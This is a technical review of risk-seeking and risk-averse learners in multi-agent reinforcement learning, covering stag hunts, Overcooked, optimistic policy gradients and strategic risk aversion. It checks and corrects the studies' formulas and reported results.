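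Risk aversion affects the errors, in opposite directions. It makes the equilibrium easier to solve for. If the solver stops at a given level of accuracy, the bound on e₃ is proportional to B/√|β|, so more risk-averse agents can use a rougher solver. But risk aversion makes the value of a random transition harder to estimate. The preprint bounds e₁, when the algorithm has m samples of the next state, by a multiple of

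exp(|β|B)/(|β|√m).

This is the same exponential cost as in Fei and Xu's Φ, but with B in place of H, so a stronger regulariser now increases the exponent. With |β| = 1, H = 10 and six actions, exp(|β|B) is about 22,000 without a regulariser and 1.3 trillion with ε = 1. The main theorem takes e₁ as given, which keeps the exponential out of sight. (The expression also goes to infinity as β goes to 0, but only because it is loose. Replacing exp(|β|B) with exp(|β|B) − 1, the most by which the exponentials can vary relative to their smallest value, removes the problem.)

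The solver's accuracy is also an assumption, because the detailed bounds combine entropic risk with an entropy regulariser, and Mazumdar and colleagues' no-regret theorem doesn't cover that combination.

### Experiments on a grid and in a kitchen

Gonzales and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 5,000 episodes and compared RQRE-OVI at several levels of risk aversion with two risk-neutral alternatives. QRE-OVI uses the same regulariser as RQRE-OVI, and NQ-OVI computes a Nash equilibrium at every step.

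The paper's reported values of τ, its risk parameter, can't safely be converted into β. The paper defines τ as −β, so a low τ should mean that an agent is almost risk-neutral. In the experiments, however, agents with low τ hunted hares, while the risk-neutral QRE-OVI agents and those with high τ hunted stags. The experiments therefore seem to use a reciprocal scale on which low τ means strong risk aversion, and the paper describes the results that way too.

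In the stag hunt on a grid, which lasts 75 steps, the least risk-averse pairs (τ of 0.5 or more) hunted stags and together earned close to 60 per episode. The most risk-averse pairs (τ of 0.05 or less) hunted hares and earned close to 20. The direction of this difference agrees with the calculations for the one-shot game, in which risk aversion raises the cooperation threshold. The choice of prey accounts for only a factor of two, because two stag hunters share 8 per successful hunt and two hare hunters share 4. The totals imply that the risk-averse pairs also completed fewer hunts, about 5 per episode compared with 7.5, even though the hares were closer.

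The agents then played with partners who, with probability δ at each step, took a fixed action, such as moving in one set direction. The most risk-averse hunters kept most of their original return as δ rose, while the stag hunters lost theirs quickly. This measure favors the hare hunters because it compares each pair's return with what that pair earned undisturbed. A stag-hunting pair would have to lose two thirds of its return before it did worse than an undisturbed hare-hunting pair.

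The other environment, Overcooked, has two agents cooking onion soup in a cramped kitchen. They must put three onions in a pot, wait, fetch a plate and deliver the soup, all within 100 steps. Both receive the same reward for each delivery, so the game tests coordination with little conflict of interest. In ordinary play, RQRE-OVI reached returns similar to QRE-OVI's at every level of risk aversion, while NQ-OVI learned more slowly and ended lower. Gonzales and colleagues attribute this to the Nash solver choosing different equilibria at different steps. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

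With δ = 0.3, moderately risk-averse agents in Overcooked kept 60 to 80 per cent of their return, while NQ-OVI, QRE-OVI and the less risk-averse agents kept under 40 per cent. QRE-OVI has the regulariser without the risk aversion, so the robustness seems to come from risk aversion. This is the paper's best evidence for a benefit from risk aversion, because here the moderately risk-averse agents did not start from a much lower return.

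Gonzales and colleagues also paired agents trained with different algorithms. Moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much reward as their NQ-OVI partners. The two agents share the reward for deliveries, so the difference must come from the smaller individual rewards for steps such as putting an onion in the pot. It shows that the risk-averse agents did more of the individually rewarded work, not that the pairs delivered more soup.

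The training curves average over five random seeds, whereas the preprint used one. The tests with disturbed partners average over 200 episodes at each noise level, which reduces the effect of luck during play but doesn't show how much retraining the agents would change the results. Both agents in a training pair always had the same τ, and none was risk-seeking. Gonzales and colleagues leave unequal pairs and risk-seeking agents to future work.

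## Simulations with risk-seeking learners

Researchers usually make agents risk-seeking to keep them from settling on a safe but poorer equilibrium when they learn independently.

### Relative overgeneralisation

An independent learner observes its own actions and rewards but not its partner's actions. Early in training, each agent judges its actions by the rewards they bring while its partner is still acting more or less at random. An action that earns a high reward only when the partner takes one particular action then looks bad, and the agents may abandon it before they have learned to coordinate. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation.

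Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, illustrate it with a game in which both agents always receive the same reward:

| Own action | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c | Average against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| b | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.67 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4.33 |

Both agents would do best by playing a, but c has the highest average payoff, so they tend to end up playing c and receive 7 instead of 10. When one agent stops playing a, a becomes a worse choice for its partner, which makes the partner more likely to stop playing it too.

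A risk-seeking agent gives the reward of 10 more weight. At β = 0.2, the entropic risk of a against a random partner is 5.70, compared with 5.13 for c, and a is the better reply at any β above about 0.13. In *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two agents share a reward of 3 if both choose A and a penalty of 6 if only one does. A risk-neutral agent should choose A only if its partner does so at least 40 per cent of the time, but a partner exploring three actions evenly chooses it a third of the time. Against that partner, A becomes the better reply when β is above about 0.16.

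Wei and Luke note that the problem requires at least three actions per agent when rewards are shared. If each agent has only two actions and the penalty for a mismatch is the same whoever causes it, both actions carry the same risk against a random partner, so the action from the better equilibrium has the higher average reward. The problem can arise with two actions in the stag hunt because its rewards are not shared. A hare hunter loses little or nothing when the partner goes after a stag alone.

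Earlier remedies built optimism into the learning rule. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes hysteretic Q-learning, which uses a larger learning rate when results are better than expected than when they are worse. Distributed Q-learning ignores the worse results altogether, which resembles an infinite β. When rewards are random, such learners can mistake a lucky action for a good one. On the Climb game, a standard test of relative overgeneralisation, Wei and Luke found distributed Q-learning among the best of seven methods, but it ranked fourth when the rewards were fully random. Their "lenient" learner starts out ignoring most bad results and gradually begins to count them, much like an agent whose β starts high and falls to 0.

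### Risk-seeking hunters in a repeated stag hunt

Noorani and Baras gave independent learners an exponential objective in *Risk-attitudes, Trust, and Emergence of Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022). In their stag hunt, hunting stag pays 5 with a partner and 0 alone, while hunting hare pays 4 if the partner hunts stag and 2 otherwise. Two agents played 100 rounds per episode, and each could observe what both had done in the previous round. They learned with a version of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. The risk-sensitive version replaces the return R with β exp(βR). (Noorani and Baras write the objective as maximising E[exp(βR)] for either sign of β, but the extra factor β in the update gives risk-averse agents the right direction.)

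Both agents in each pair had the same β. The last column gives the cooperation threshold for a single round, calculated from the payoffs:

| β | What the agents learned | Cooperation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | both hunt hare, sooner than at β = −0.25 | 0.987 |
| −0.25 | both hunt hare | 0.829 |
| 0 | both hunt hare, by about episode 2,500 | 0.667 |
| 0.25 | one hunts stag half the time, the other never | 0.457 |
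| 1 | both hunt stag, within about ten episodes | 0.064 |

One agent's initial probability of hunting stag was above the risk-neutral threshold of two thirds, and the other's was below it. The results at both ends of the table agree in direction with the theorems of Mohammadi and colleagues on long-run selection.

The pair with β = 0.25 did not reach an equilibrium. The agent that hunted stag half the time averaged 1 per round, whereas always hunting hare would have given it 2. Its partner never hunted stag, although a 50 per cent chance of company is above the 0.457 threshold for doing so. For a large population with this β and rare random mistakes, the long-run theory predicts the stag equilibrium, because β exceeds this game's critical value of about 0.20. So a coefficient large enough in theory may still be too small for two particular learners with particular starting policies.

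Noorani and Baras interpret the results in terms of trust, which they describe as a willingness to be vulnerable to a partner while expecting the partner to do no harm. The dual form of entropic risk gives this interpretation some support, but a risk-seeking hunter may estimate the odds correctly and still prefer the gamble. At β = 1, it would hunt stag even if it expected its partner to join in only 7 per cent of the time, and few people would call that trust.

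The experiment is best read as an early demonstration. It covers one game and shows learning curves from one pair of agents for each β, not averages over repeated runs. The differences in speed are also hard to interpret, because β changes the size of the learning steps as well as the agents' attitude to risk. Without discounting, 100 successful stag hunts return 500, and at β = 1 the update would multiply that episode's gradient by exp(500), or about 10^217. Noorani and Baras also paired agents with different risk coefficients, but they report only that the outcome depended on both agents' attitudes to risk, their initial policies and the payoffs.

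### An optimistic policy gradient

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, offers a more developed method for agents that share one reward. Its optimistic value function is the joint-action objective described earlier, which applies entropic risk to the agents' actions and a plain average to the transitions. To improve a policy, the agents need to know how this value changes when a joint action a becomes slightly more likely in a state s:

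1. The value is V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a π(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a)). Differentiating it with respect to π(a | s) gives (1/β) exp(βA(s, a)), where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, the amount by which a is better than the state's value.
2. The policy at later states matters too, because it affects Q(s, a). A small change in Q(s, a) changes V(s) by π(a | s) exp(βA(s, a)) times as much. These factors sum to 1 over the joint actions, so they form a policy of their own, the optimistic policy π̂.
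3. Repeating this step by step from the starting state gives each state s a weight d̂(s), the discounted share of time that the agents would spend in s if they followed π̂.

The gradient is therefore

∇V(s₀) = 1/(β(1 − γ)) × Σ_s d̂(s) Σ_a π(a | s) exp(βA(s, a)) ∇log π(a | s).

Subtracting 1 from every exponential leaves the gradient unchanged because the action probabilities always sum to 1. An advantage of A then counts as (exp(βA) − 1)/β, which approaches A as β goes to 0 and gives the ordinary policy gradient. At β = 1, an advantage of 2 counts as 6.39 and one of −2 as −0.86. This value never falls below −1/β, however badly a joint action turns out, so a few failures with an exploring partner do little to lower the probability of an agent's action.

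A simpler rule has a similar effect. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) sets negative advantages to 0. The method did better than strong baselines on 13 of 19 cooperative tasks and matched them on the other six.

Optimism does not remove the poorer equilibrium. If all agents play deterministic policies, the KL penalty rules out any shift to other actions, and the optimistic value equals the ordinary one. Assuming that every state has some chance of being the starting state, Zhang and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy is a stationary point of their objective, where following the gradient brings no improvement, exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. A positive β can therefore change which equilibrium the agents reach from a given start, but agents that already play the poorer one have no incentive to leave it.

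### Learning without seeing the partner's action

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that each agent can run on its own. The agent stores Z(s) = exp(βV(s)) for every state. If transitions are deterministic, a joint action that yields reward r and leads to state s′ satisfies

exp(βQ) = exp(βr) × Z(s′)^γ.

The agent can calculate the right-hand side after each step, and it keeps a running average for each state and each of its own actions. It doesn't need to see what its partner did, because the partner's random choices enter the average as they occur. Averaging again over its own actions gives a new estimate of Z(s). The agent then shifts its policy towards actions with high averages, or simply plays the action with the highest. (The formula for Z in the paper leaves out a factor of β. In a task that never ends, this rescales every estimate by the same amount and does not affect the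 choice of action.)

The algorithm needs deterministic transitions because the optimistic value function takes a plain average over next states, whereas the agent averages exponentials. If transitions were random, the agent's exponential average would include that randomness as well as the partner's behaviour, and the agent would become risk-seeking about both.

The first experiment is a small gridworld in which each agent moves around a ring of four positions. The best outcome is for both agents to stay at position 2, but they incur a penalty of 10 if one of them moves to position 1 or 3. Staying at position 4 is a poorer equilibrium that is less sensitive to mistakes. Using exact values instead of samples, the risk-neutral method produced a policy that kept both agents at position 4 most of the time, while the optimistic method's policy mostly kept them at position 2. The optimistic method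 can therefore escape relative overgeneralisation, but Zhang and colleagues show only one learned policy for each method, so the experiment doesn't establish how often it does so.

In the second experiment, two agents jointly control a table and try to keep a ball at its centre. The agents learned from samples, and Zhang and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of the final return over ten random seeds:

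| Method | Final return |
|---|---|
| Optimistic, β = 0.04 | 169.2 ± 1.6 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.01 | 168.6 ± 2.0 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.003 | 168.1 ± 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 ± 2.0 |
| Plain Q-learning | 167.1 ± 4.1 |

The optimistic versions score only slightly higher than the other two methods, although Zhang and colleagues write that they "consistently outperform" them. The best optimistic setting is 1.3 above hysteretic learning and 2.1 above plain Q-learning, about 1 per cent in each case. Each gap is roughly one and a half times its standard error, so with ten seeds either could easily be chance, even before allowing for the choice of the best of three settings. The drop in spread from 4.1 to 1.6 is better supported, and it suggests that optimism helps mainly by preventing occasional bad runs. Hysteretic learning also achieves much of this reduction.

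### Lowering β during the search

If optimism is useful mainly for finding the better equilibrium, the agents can give it up afterwards. In *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan start with a positive β, reduce it steadily to 0, and finish with risk-neutral updates. The final policy is therefore a local optimum for expected return.

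In one example, two agents share a reward of 2 if both play a, 6 if both play b, and −10 if they differ. Both start by playing a 90 per cent of the time. A risk-neutral agent's best reply is a, which has an expected reward of 0.8, compared with −8.4 for b, so the pair settles on the reward of 2. With β above about 0.55, the first agent switches to b, its partner follows, and they stay there when β returns to 0. The switch lowers the expected reward at the time, and it helps only because the partner can respond before the agents' policies are evaluated. If rewards during learning also counted, the agents would be penalised for the mismatch.

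Sinha and colleagues tested the method on standard planning problems in which teammates share a reward but see different things. They combined risk-seeking with small policy changes, in which each update moves an agent only part of the way to its new best reply, and then removed each component in turn. These are the results for ten-step problems:

| Task | Neither | Risk-seeking only | Small changes only | Both |
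|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a door from noisy clues | −20.0 | −20.0 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| Pushing boxes together | 103.3 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 223.8 |
| Coordinating Mars rovers | 17.7 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 26.3 |

Risk-seeking alone helped in the rover task, made no difference in the door task and nearly halved the return in the box-pushing task. Combined with small policy changes, it gave the best result in all three. One likely reason small changes help is that full best replies make policies deterministic after the first round. If its partner has no chance of playing b, even a very risk-seeking agent gives no weight to the outcome where both play b.

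The comparison probably favours the combination somewhat, because Sinha and colleagues tuned β and the size of the changes for the full method and then reused those settings. They also report the best of five starting policies, which is less representative of a typical run. The agents calculated their replies from a known model, so the experiment tests whether optimism helps planning, without the errors of learning from samples.

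### Self-interested agents

Shared rewards make optimism relatively safe, since a teammate cannot gain at an agent's expense. Liu and Fang (2023), in *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, instead trained agents that each maximised their own reward. Agents using their method, ARSP, learn the distribution of returns for every action and choose the action with the highest expected return plus bonuses for possible high returns. The bonuses shrink to 0 over training, so the agents end up maximising expected return, as in the work of Sinha and colleagues.

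The main bonus comes from Wang's transform, a risk measure from insurance that gives the best outcomes more weight by shifting probabilities along a normal curve. At a risk-seeking setting of one standard deviation, a 50 per cent chance of winning is treated as 84 per cent, so a coin flip for 4 or nothing is worth 3.37. Doubling the prize exactly doubles this value, whereas the entropic value at β = 1 more than doubles. No fixed value of β is therefore equivalent to a given ARSP setting.

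Liu and Fang used ten-round versions of two games. In the stag hunt, two agents who both hunt stag get 2 each, an agent who hunts hare always gets 1, and one who hunts stag alone loses 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Over five random seeds, ARSP agents learned to cooperate in every round of both games. None of the other methods tested did so reliably, including one designed to influence how the opponent learns.

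The stag hunt is very hard for risk-neutral learners, because stag is the better reply only if the partner hunts it at least eleven times in twelve. Liu and Fang calculate the probability that policy-gradient learners with random starting policies find the better equilibrium, and their formula gives 0.7 per cent for these payoffs. The formula counts only pairs in which both hunters start above the threshold, but some pairs with one hunter above and one below also succeed. Under exact gradient ascent on the two probabilities, the true figure is about 1.4 per cent. For an entropic agent with β = 1, stag becomes the better reply once the partner hunts it 37 per cent of the time.

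Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is more surprising, since defection dominates in a single round at every β. But the agents base their choices on the previous round and don't count rounds, so they can't plan to defect only at the end. Against a partner who copies its last move, an agent earns 20 by always cooperating and 3 by always defecting. Self-interested agents can therefore keep cooperating once they have learned to punish defection, and the bonus may help them discover this.

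Two comparisons help show how much of the success is due to risk-seeking. A baseline that used Wang's transform differently, by sampling returns from the distorted distribution, did not learn to cooperate in either game, so a risk-seeking attitude was not enough by itself. Removing the bonus from ARSP in two grid games, Monster-Hunt and Escalation, made learning slower and more variable and lowered the final return. Monster-Hunt is much like a stag hunt, because the agents get 5 each for catching a monster together and lose 10 for meeting it alone, but can also collect apples worth 2. Liu and Fang did not test ARSP without the bonus in the prisoner's dilemma, the game with the sharpest conflict of interest.

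### Exploitative partners and conflicting interests

Liu and Fang also paired trained ARSP agents with partners who defected. The full method includes a component that learns to predict the other agent's actions and keeps adapting during play, which requires seeing those actions. The table gives the ARSP agent's average return over 100 episodes:

| Game | Cooperative partner, no prediction | Defecting partner, no prediction | Defecting partner, with prediction |
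|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 20 | −100 | 0.65 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | −5 | −1.08 |
| Monster-Hunt | 20.62 | −15.03 | −12.07 |
| Escalation | 9.45 | −0.55 | 0.18 |

Without prediction, the agent hunted stag alone in all ten rounds and lost 10 each time. Prediction prevented most of this loss, but always hunting hare would have returned 10. In Monster-Hunt, prediction helped only a little. The bonus had faded by then, so these losses came more from what the agents had learned through optimism than from a positive β during play. Training with a cooperative partner had taught them to cooperate but gave them little practice at recognising a partner who would not. Gonzales and colleagues saw a related weakness in their less risk-averse stag hunters, whose returns fell sharply when a partner acted erratically.

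Learners that use different methods may also fail to coordinate, even when none of them is adversarial. Wei and Luke cite experiments from 2006 in which lenient learners easily found the best equilibrium with each other but had difficulty with other kinds of learner. Zhang and colleagues gave both agents the same algorithm and the same reward, and note that the shared reward keeps the agents' optimism aligned.

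The choice of games also favours risk-seeking. In a stag hunt the riskier action also helps the partner, so a risk-seeking learner will cooperate more almost by construction. None of these experiments includes chicken, where the riskier action hurts the partner and the earlier calculations predict frequent crashes between risk-seeking drivers.

*Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* comes closer to a test with conflicting interests. In this 2024 study, players decide whether to contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied and shared out, so each may prefer that the others contribute. Their utility is not entropic, but it has a risk parameter, where 1 is risk-neutral and higher values are more risk-seeking. Greater appetite for risk generally led to more cooperation. But when the players' parameters varied moderately around 1 and they knew the multiplier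 exactly, cooperation broke down at the two high multipliers (3.5 and 6.5) that would otherwise have supported it. Defection persisted at the two low ones (0.5 and 1.5). A group that was risk-neutral on average therefore did not behave like a group of identical risk-neutral players.

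## Simulations with risk-averse learners

Two studies that trained risk-averse learners seem to reach different conclusions about whether risk aversion helps agents work together. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) found that risk-averse agents share the work more evenly and do better with new partners. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue that risk aversion over returns makes cooperation harder to sustain.

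### Caution about the partner

Qu and colleagues study games in which all agents receive a shared reward, minus a private penalty for each agent's effort. Each agent maximises the aggregate version of entropic risk, with an entropy regulariser of strength ε. They call this strategic risk aversion because the agent is cautious about its partner's choices, not about chance events in the environment. Their risk parameter τ equals −β.

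In one of their examples, two agents each choose whether to contribute. Both receive 1 if at least one contributes, and contributing costs 0.4. A contributor always gets 0.6, while an agent that does not contribute gets 1 if the other does and 0 otherwise. This is a form of chicken in which contributing, like swerving, is the safe action, and each agent would prefer the other to do it.

With ε = 0.2, risk-neutral agents have a symmetric equilibrium and two lopsided ones, in which one agent contributes 88 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. As the agents become more risk-averse, the free-rider gives more weight to the possibility that its partner will stop contributing, so it contributes more itself. The lopsided equilibria merge with the symmetric one at β ≈ −0.83, and at β = −10 both agents contribute 79 per cent of the time.

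The example also shows why free-riding is a problem with new partners. Suppose that training is equally likely to make either agent the free-rider, and that agents from different training runs are then paired. The combined payoff of the two agents is, on average:

| | Partner from the same run | Partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, one agent free-rides | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| β = −10 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

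The risk-neutral pair earns more together because one contribution is enough and a second is wasted. But a quarter of the mixed pairs are two free-riders, who earn only 0.55 between them. Risk aversion therefore lowers the payoff with a familiar partner but raises it with an unfamiliar one.

Qu and colleagues prove a general version for symmetric two-player games. They measure free-riding by the difference between the two agents' expected costs, and show that this difference is at most δ in every equilibrium once |β| exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the payoffs and ε. As |β| grows, each agent's strategy approaches the one that is best in the worst case, which in a symmetric game is the same for both agents. The bound is loose. In the example, it guarantees a cost difference below 0.1 only when |β| is in the hundreds. It also limits only the difference in effort, so two agents who do nothing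 satisfy it.

Another of their theorems concerns the amount of effort. Two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1. Their shared reward is minus half the squared gap between their total force and 1, and each pays half the square of its own force. Risk-neutral robots each push with an average force of 1/3, which leaves them short of the target. A risk-averse robot plans for a partner that pushes less than it really does, and so pushes harder, with an average force of

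1/(3 − |β|ε/2).

At |β|ε = 1, each robot pushes with the force that maximises their combined payoff, 0.4, as if its partner were pushing with only 0.2. Excluding the loss from random play, each robot's payoff rises from −0.111 at |β|ε = 0 to −0.100 at |β|ε = 1, then falls towards −0.125 as |β|ε approaches 2. The effect depends on the partner being random, and at ε = 1 this randomness lowers each robot's payoff by 0.75. A smaller ε with a proportionally larger |β| gives the same gain with a smaller loss.

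The theorem covers games with quadratic rewards, where the expected shared reward rises strictly with risk aversion up to a limit. It assumes diminishing returns to total effort, so one agent's effort matters more when the others do less.

### Training against an adversary

To apply this in larger environments, Qu and colleagues modify independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent improves its own policy in small steps. In their version, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), each agent trains with an adversary in place of its partner, and the adversary learns along with it. They take these adversaries from Mazumdar and colleagues, who used them to compute an RQE.

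The adversary's KL penalty is fairly light at β = −10, the value used in most of the experiments. If the adversary makes a partner always take an action that the partner would normally take 1 per cent of the time, the penalty is log(100)/10, or 0.46, per step. In the kitchen task described below, a single delivery earns a reward of 10.

Qu and colleagues prove that a gradient method based on the same idea converges to the unique RQE in two-player matrix games, but only under a very restrictive condition. For two identical agents with two actions each, ε must be more than twice the range of payoffs, which makes both agents choose their worse action at least 38 per cent of the time. The experiments use ε between 0 and 0.1, so the theorem has little bearing on them.

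### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

The experiments compare SRPO with IPPO, giving both the same number of environment interactions and the same ε. Agents from different training runs then play together without further learning.

| Task | β for SRPO | Runs per method | SRPO compared with IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen grid | −10 | 30 | Higher return with familiar and unfamiliar partners |
| Tag | −10 | 30 | Slightly lower in training, higher with a new partner or opponent |
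| Warehouse | −20 | 10 | No loss with the four robots of training, much higher with ten |
| Hanabi | −0.01 | 10 | Smaller drop with unfamiliar partners |
| Debate on maths problems | −10 | 1 per language model | 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points more accurate with unfamiliar partners |

The kitchen is a simplified Overcooked on a five-by-five grid. Two agents share a reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot, while each loses 0.2 for every move it makes and 2 for a collision. In all 30 IPPO runs, one agent learned to avoid moving and let its partner do the work. With SRPO, both agents carried onions, and their returns hardly changed with new partners. Free-riding disappeared as |β| increased, much as it did in the contribution example.

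Another baseline, fictitious co-play, trained an agent against 30 frozen partners, saved at three stages of each of ten training runs. It did worse than SRPO because the partners, despite coming from different runs and stages, behaved so similarly that the agent learned to free-ride on them.

In Tag, two chasers try to catch a runner and share a reward when either touches it. Qu and colleagues found that IPPO chasers relied on conventions developed with their training partner and on the habits of the runner they had trained against. Their returns fell sharply when the partner or the runner changed. SRPO chasers earned slightly lower returns in training, but their returns fell much less after such changes.

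The warehouse robots deliver requested goods and must avoid one another. They all share one policy, and in each training episode a randomly chosen robot plays the adversary. IPPO's delivery rate fell quickly as the number of robots grew, because they collided more often. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, SRPO's score also fell with unfamiliar partners, but less than IPPO's.

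Qu and colleagues found that making play more random by raising ε did not have the same effect as risk aversion. In earlier work, raising ε had improved IPPO's results with new partners in Hanabi, but it did not work in the kitchen or in Tag.

The debate experiment applies the method to language models. Two models answer a grade-school maths problem, read each other's answers and revise their own, for three rounds in all. Each was trained separately, and the score is the share of problems that both get right at the end:

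| Sizes of the two models, in billions of parameters | IPPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 64.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 70.6% | 73.2% |

SRPO models were also 1.7 to 8.5 points more accurate individually when they debated an untuned model from another family. When only one of the two models began with the right answer, SRPO pairs ended with both right more often and both wrong less often.

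The improvement appears in every pairing, but each model was trained only once with each method, so the reported error margins cover repeated evaluations but not repeated training. Under IPPO, the largest model did 14 points better with the smallest partner than with the second largest, so differences between individual models can be as large as the biggest gain from SRPO. Qu and colleagues call this experiment preliminary. The grid and warehouse results are much stronger evidence because they come from 10 to 30 runs each.

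### Risk aversion in the stag hunt

Ganguly and colleagues start with two agents that already hunt stag together. Each keeps exploring and updating its policy, which makes it look unreliable to the other. If a few lone stag hunts push an agent's estimate of its partner's reliability below the cooperation threshold, the agent switches to hare, which gives its partner reason to do the same.

One might give the agents a risk-averse objective to make them robust. Ganguly and colleagues consider entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which is closely related to entropic risk. Entropic risk penalizes an adversary for distorting the probabilities of outcomes, whereas EVaR allows any distortion with a KL divergence of at most log(1/(1 − α)), where the level α is between 0 and 1. The agent then values a gamble at the lowest average return the adversary can produce within this limit. Unlike entropic risk,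 this value doubles when all rewards double.

For a normally distributed return, the entropic value at risk at level α equals the mean minus k standard deviations, with k = √(2 log(1/(1 − α))). Ganguly and colleagues use this form as an approximation in the stag hunt. They call the coefficient β and treat it as the level α, but it is written k here because a positive value means risk-averse. They later use values of 1 and 2, which are impossible as levels but, as values of k, correspond to levels of 0.39 and 0.86.

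Let stag pay r_c with a partner and r_s alone, let hare always pay r_h, and write Δ for r_c − r_s. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag has mean r_s + qΔ and standard deviation Δ√(q(1 − q)). The agent is indifferent when

r_s + qΔ − kΔ√(q(1 − q)) = r_h.

Dividing by Δ gives q = p\* + k√(q(1 − q)), where p\* = (r_h − r_s)/Δ is the risk-neutral threshold. For small k, the threshold therefore rises by about k√(p\*(1 − p\*)). The paper's formula divides this by Δ once more, which is a mistake. Doubling all payoffs would then change the threshold, although it only doubles both sides of the condition. For their example payoffs of 5, −5 and 2, the difference is large:

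| k | Threshold from the printed formula | Threshold from the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.705 | 0.744 |
| 1 | 0.746 | 0.939 |
| 2 | 0.792 | 0.980 |

The proposition therefore gets the direction of the effect right but understates its size. The exact entropic threshold also rises with risk aversion, because hare is the safe action. This agrees with the finding that robustness hurts cooperation, although Ganguly and colleagues call that finding a paradox.

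### Damping the update

Their proposed remedy leaves the objective alone and changes how fast the agent learns. Robust Adaptive Trust-Region Learning (RATTL) keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often the partner hunts stag. After each stag hunt, it multiplies the advantage, the amount by which the reward exceeded a baseline b, by the trust factor

1/(1 + k p̂(1 − p̂)).

Updates after hunting hare are unchanged, because the partner cannot affect that payoff. The trust factor is 1 for a fully predictable partner and smallest for one that hunts stag half the time. The paper describes it as approaching 0 in that case, but at k = 1 it is never below 0.8.

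The paper's theorem states that damping lowers the cooperation threshold by k p\*(1 − p\*)/Δ. Solving the condition in its proof instead gives a threshold of

p\* − k p̂(1 − p̂)(b − r_h)/Δ,

which matches the theorem only if the baseline exceeds the hare payoff by exactly 1. Here the baseline is the agent's average past reward. After a long run of successful hunts it is close to 5, and at k = 1 the threshold falls from 0.70 to about 0.63. If the baseline is below 2, damping raises the threshold. If the baseline always equalled the agent's current expected reward, damping would have no effect on the threshold at all. The method can therefore help agents keep cooperating, which is its purpose, by letting the memory of good hunts outweigh a few bad ones. It offers no such help to agents who have yet to succeed.

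Two other parts of the theory need correction. The paper lists predicted thresholds at k = 1 for three games, but two of them, 0.58 and 0.45, should be 0.68 and 0.55 according to its own formula. It labels the second of these games "Chicken", but the payoffs are those of another stag hunt. Both terms of the paper's bound on lost welfare rise with k, so the bound is lowest at k = 0. The paper derives an optimal k from this bound by mistakenly treating one of the terms as falling.

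In the main experiment, agents trained for 3,000 episodes of a repeated stag hunt against a randomly behaving partner. The middle column of the table gives the frequency of hunting stag when Ganguly and colleagues added further noise to the partner's strategy. The last column compares welfare with that of an agent that plays safe, without the added noise:

| Method | Hunts stag | Welfare relative to safe play |
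|---|---|---|
| RATTL, k = 1 (damped updates) | over 92% | 2.88 |
| Ordinary updates | about 75% | 2.51 |
| RATTL, k = −1 (amplified updates) | about 10% | 1.27 |

The method therefore fails when k is negative, and adding noise to the rewards changed little. But the partner makes the results hard to interpret. Its strategy is redrawn at every step from a distribution that treats stag and hare alike, so it should hunt stag about half the time. With payoffs of 5, −5 and 2, an agent that always hunted stag would then average 0, compared with 2 for hare. Continuing to hunt stag would be a mistake, because the partner does not learn and so the agent's choices cannot lead it to hunt stag more often.

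### Whether the two studies conflict

The agents in Ganguly and colleagues' work are averse to risk in the return, while those in Qu and colleagues' work are averse to risk in the partner's policy. This difference matters little in a one-state stag hunt, where the partner's action is the only source of risk.

The games explain more. In the contribution example, effort is the safe action, because it pays the same whatever the partner does. In the stag hunt, effort pays only if the partner makes it too. Both games have the form that Qu and colleagues study. In the first version of the stag hunt, where hare always pays 2, the shared reward is 6 if both hunt stag and 2 otherwise, and hunting stag has a private cost of 2. Without a regulariser, β has opposite effects on effort in the two games:

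| | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each agent contributes in the symmetric equilibrium of the contribution game | 71% | 60% | 48% |
| How likely a partner must be to hunt stag before an agent does | 88% | 50% | 12% |

The theorem on free-riding also covers this stag hunt. At β = −10 and ε = 0.2, both agents almost always hunt hare. Neither makes an effort, so neither free-rides. The theorem on total effort assumes diminishing returns, so it does not apply to the stag hunt. The two studies' main claims are therefore compatible, because risk aversion favours the safe action, which is to hold back in the stag hunt and to work in the other game.

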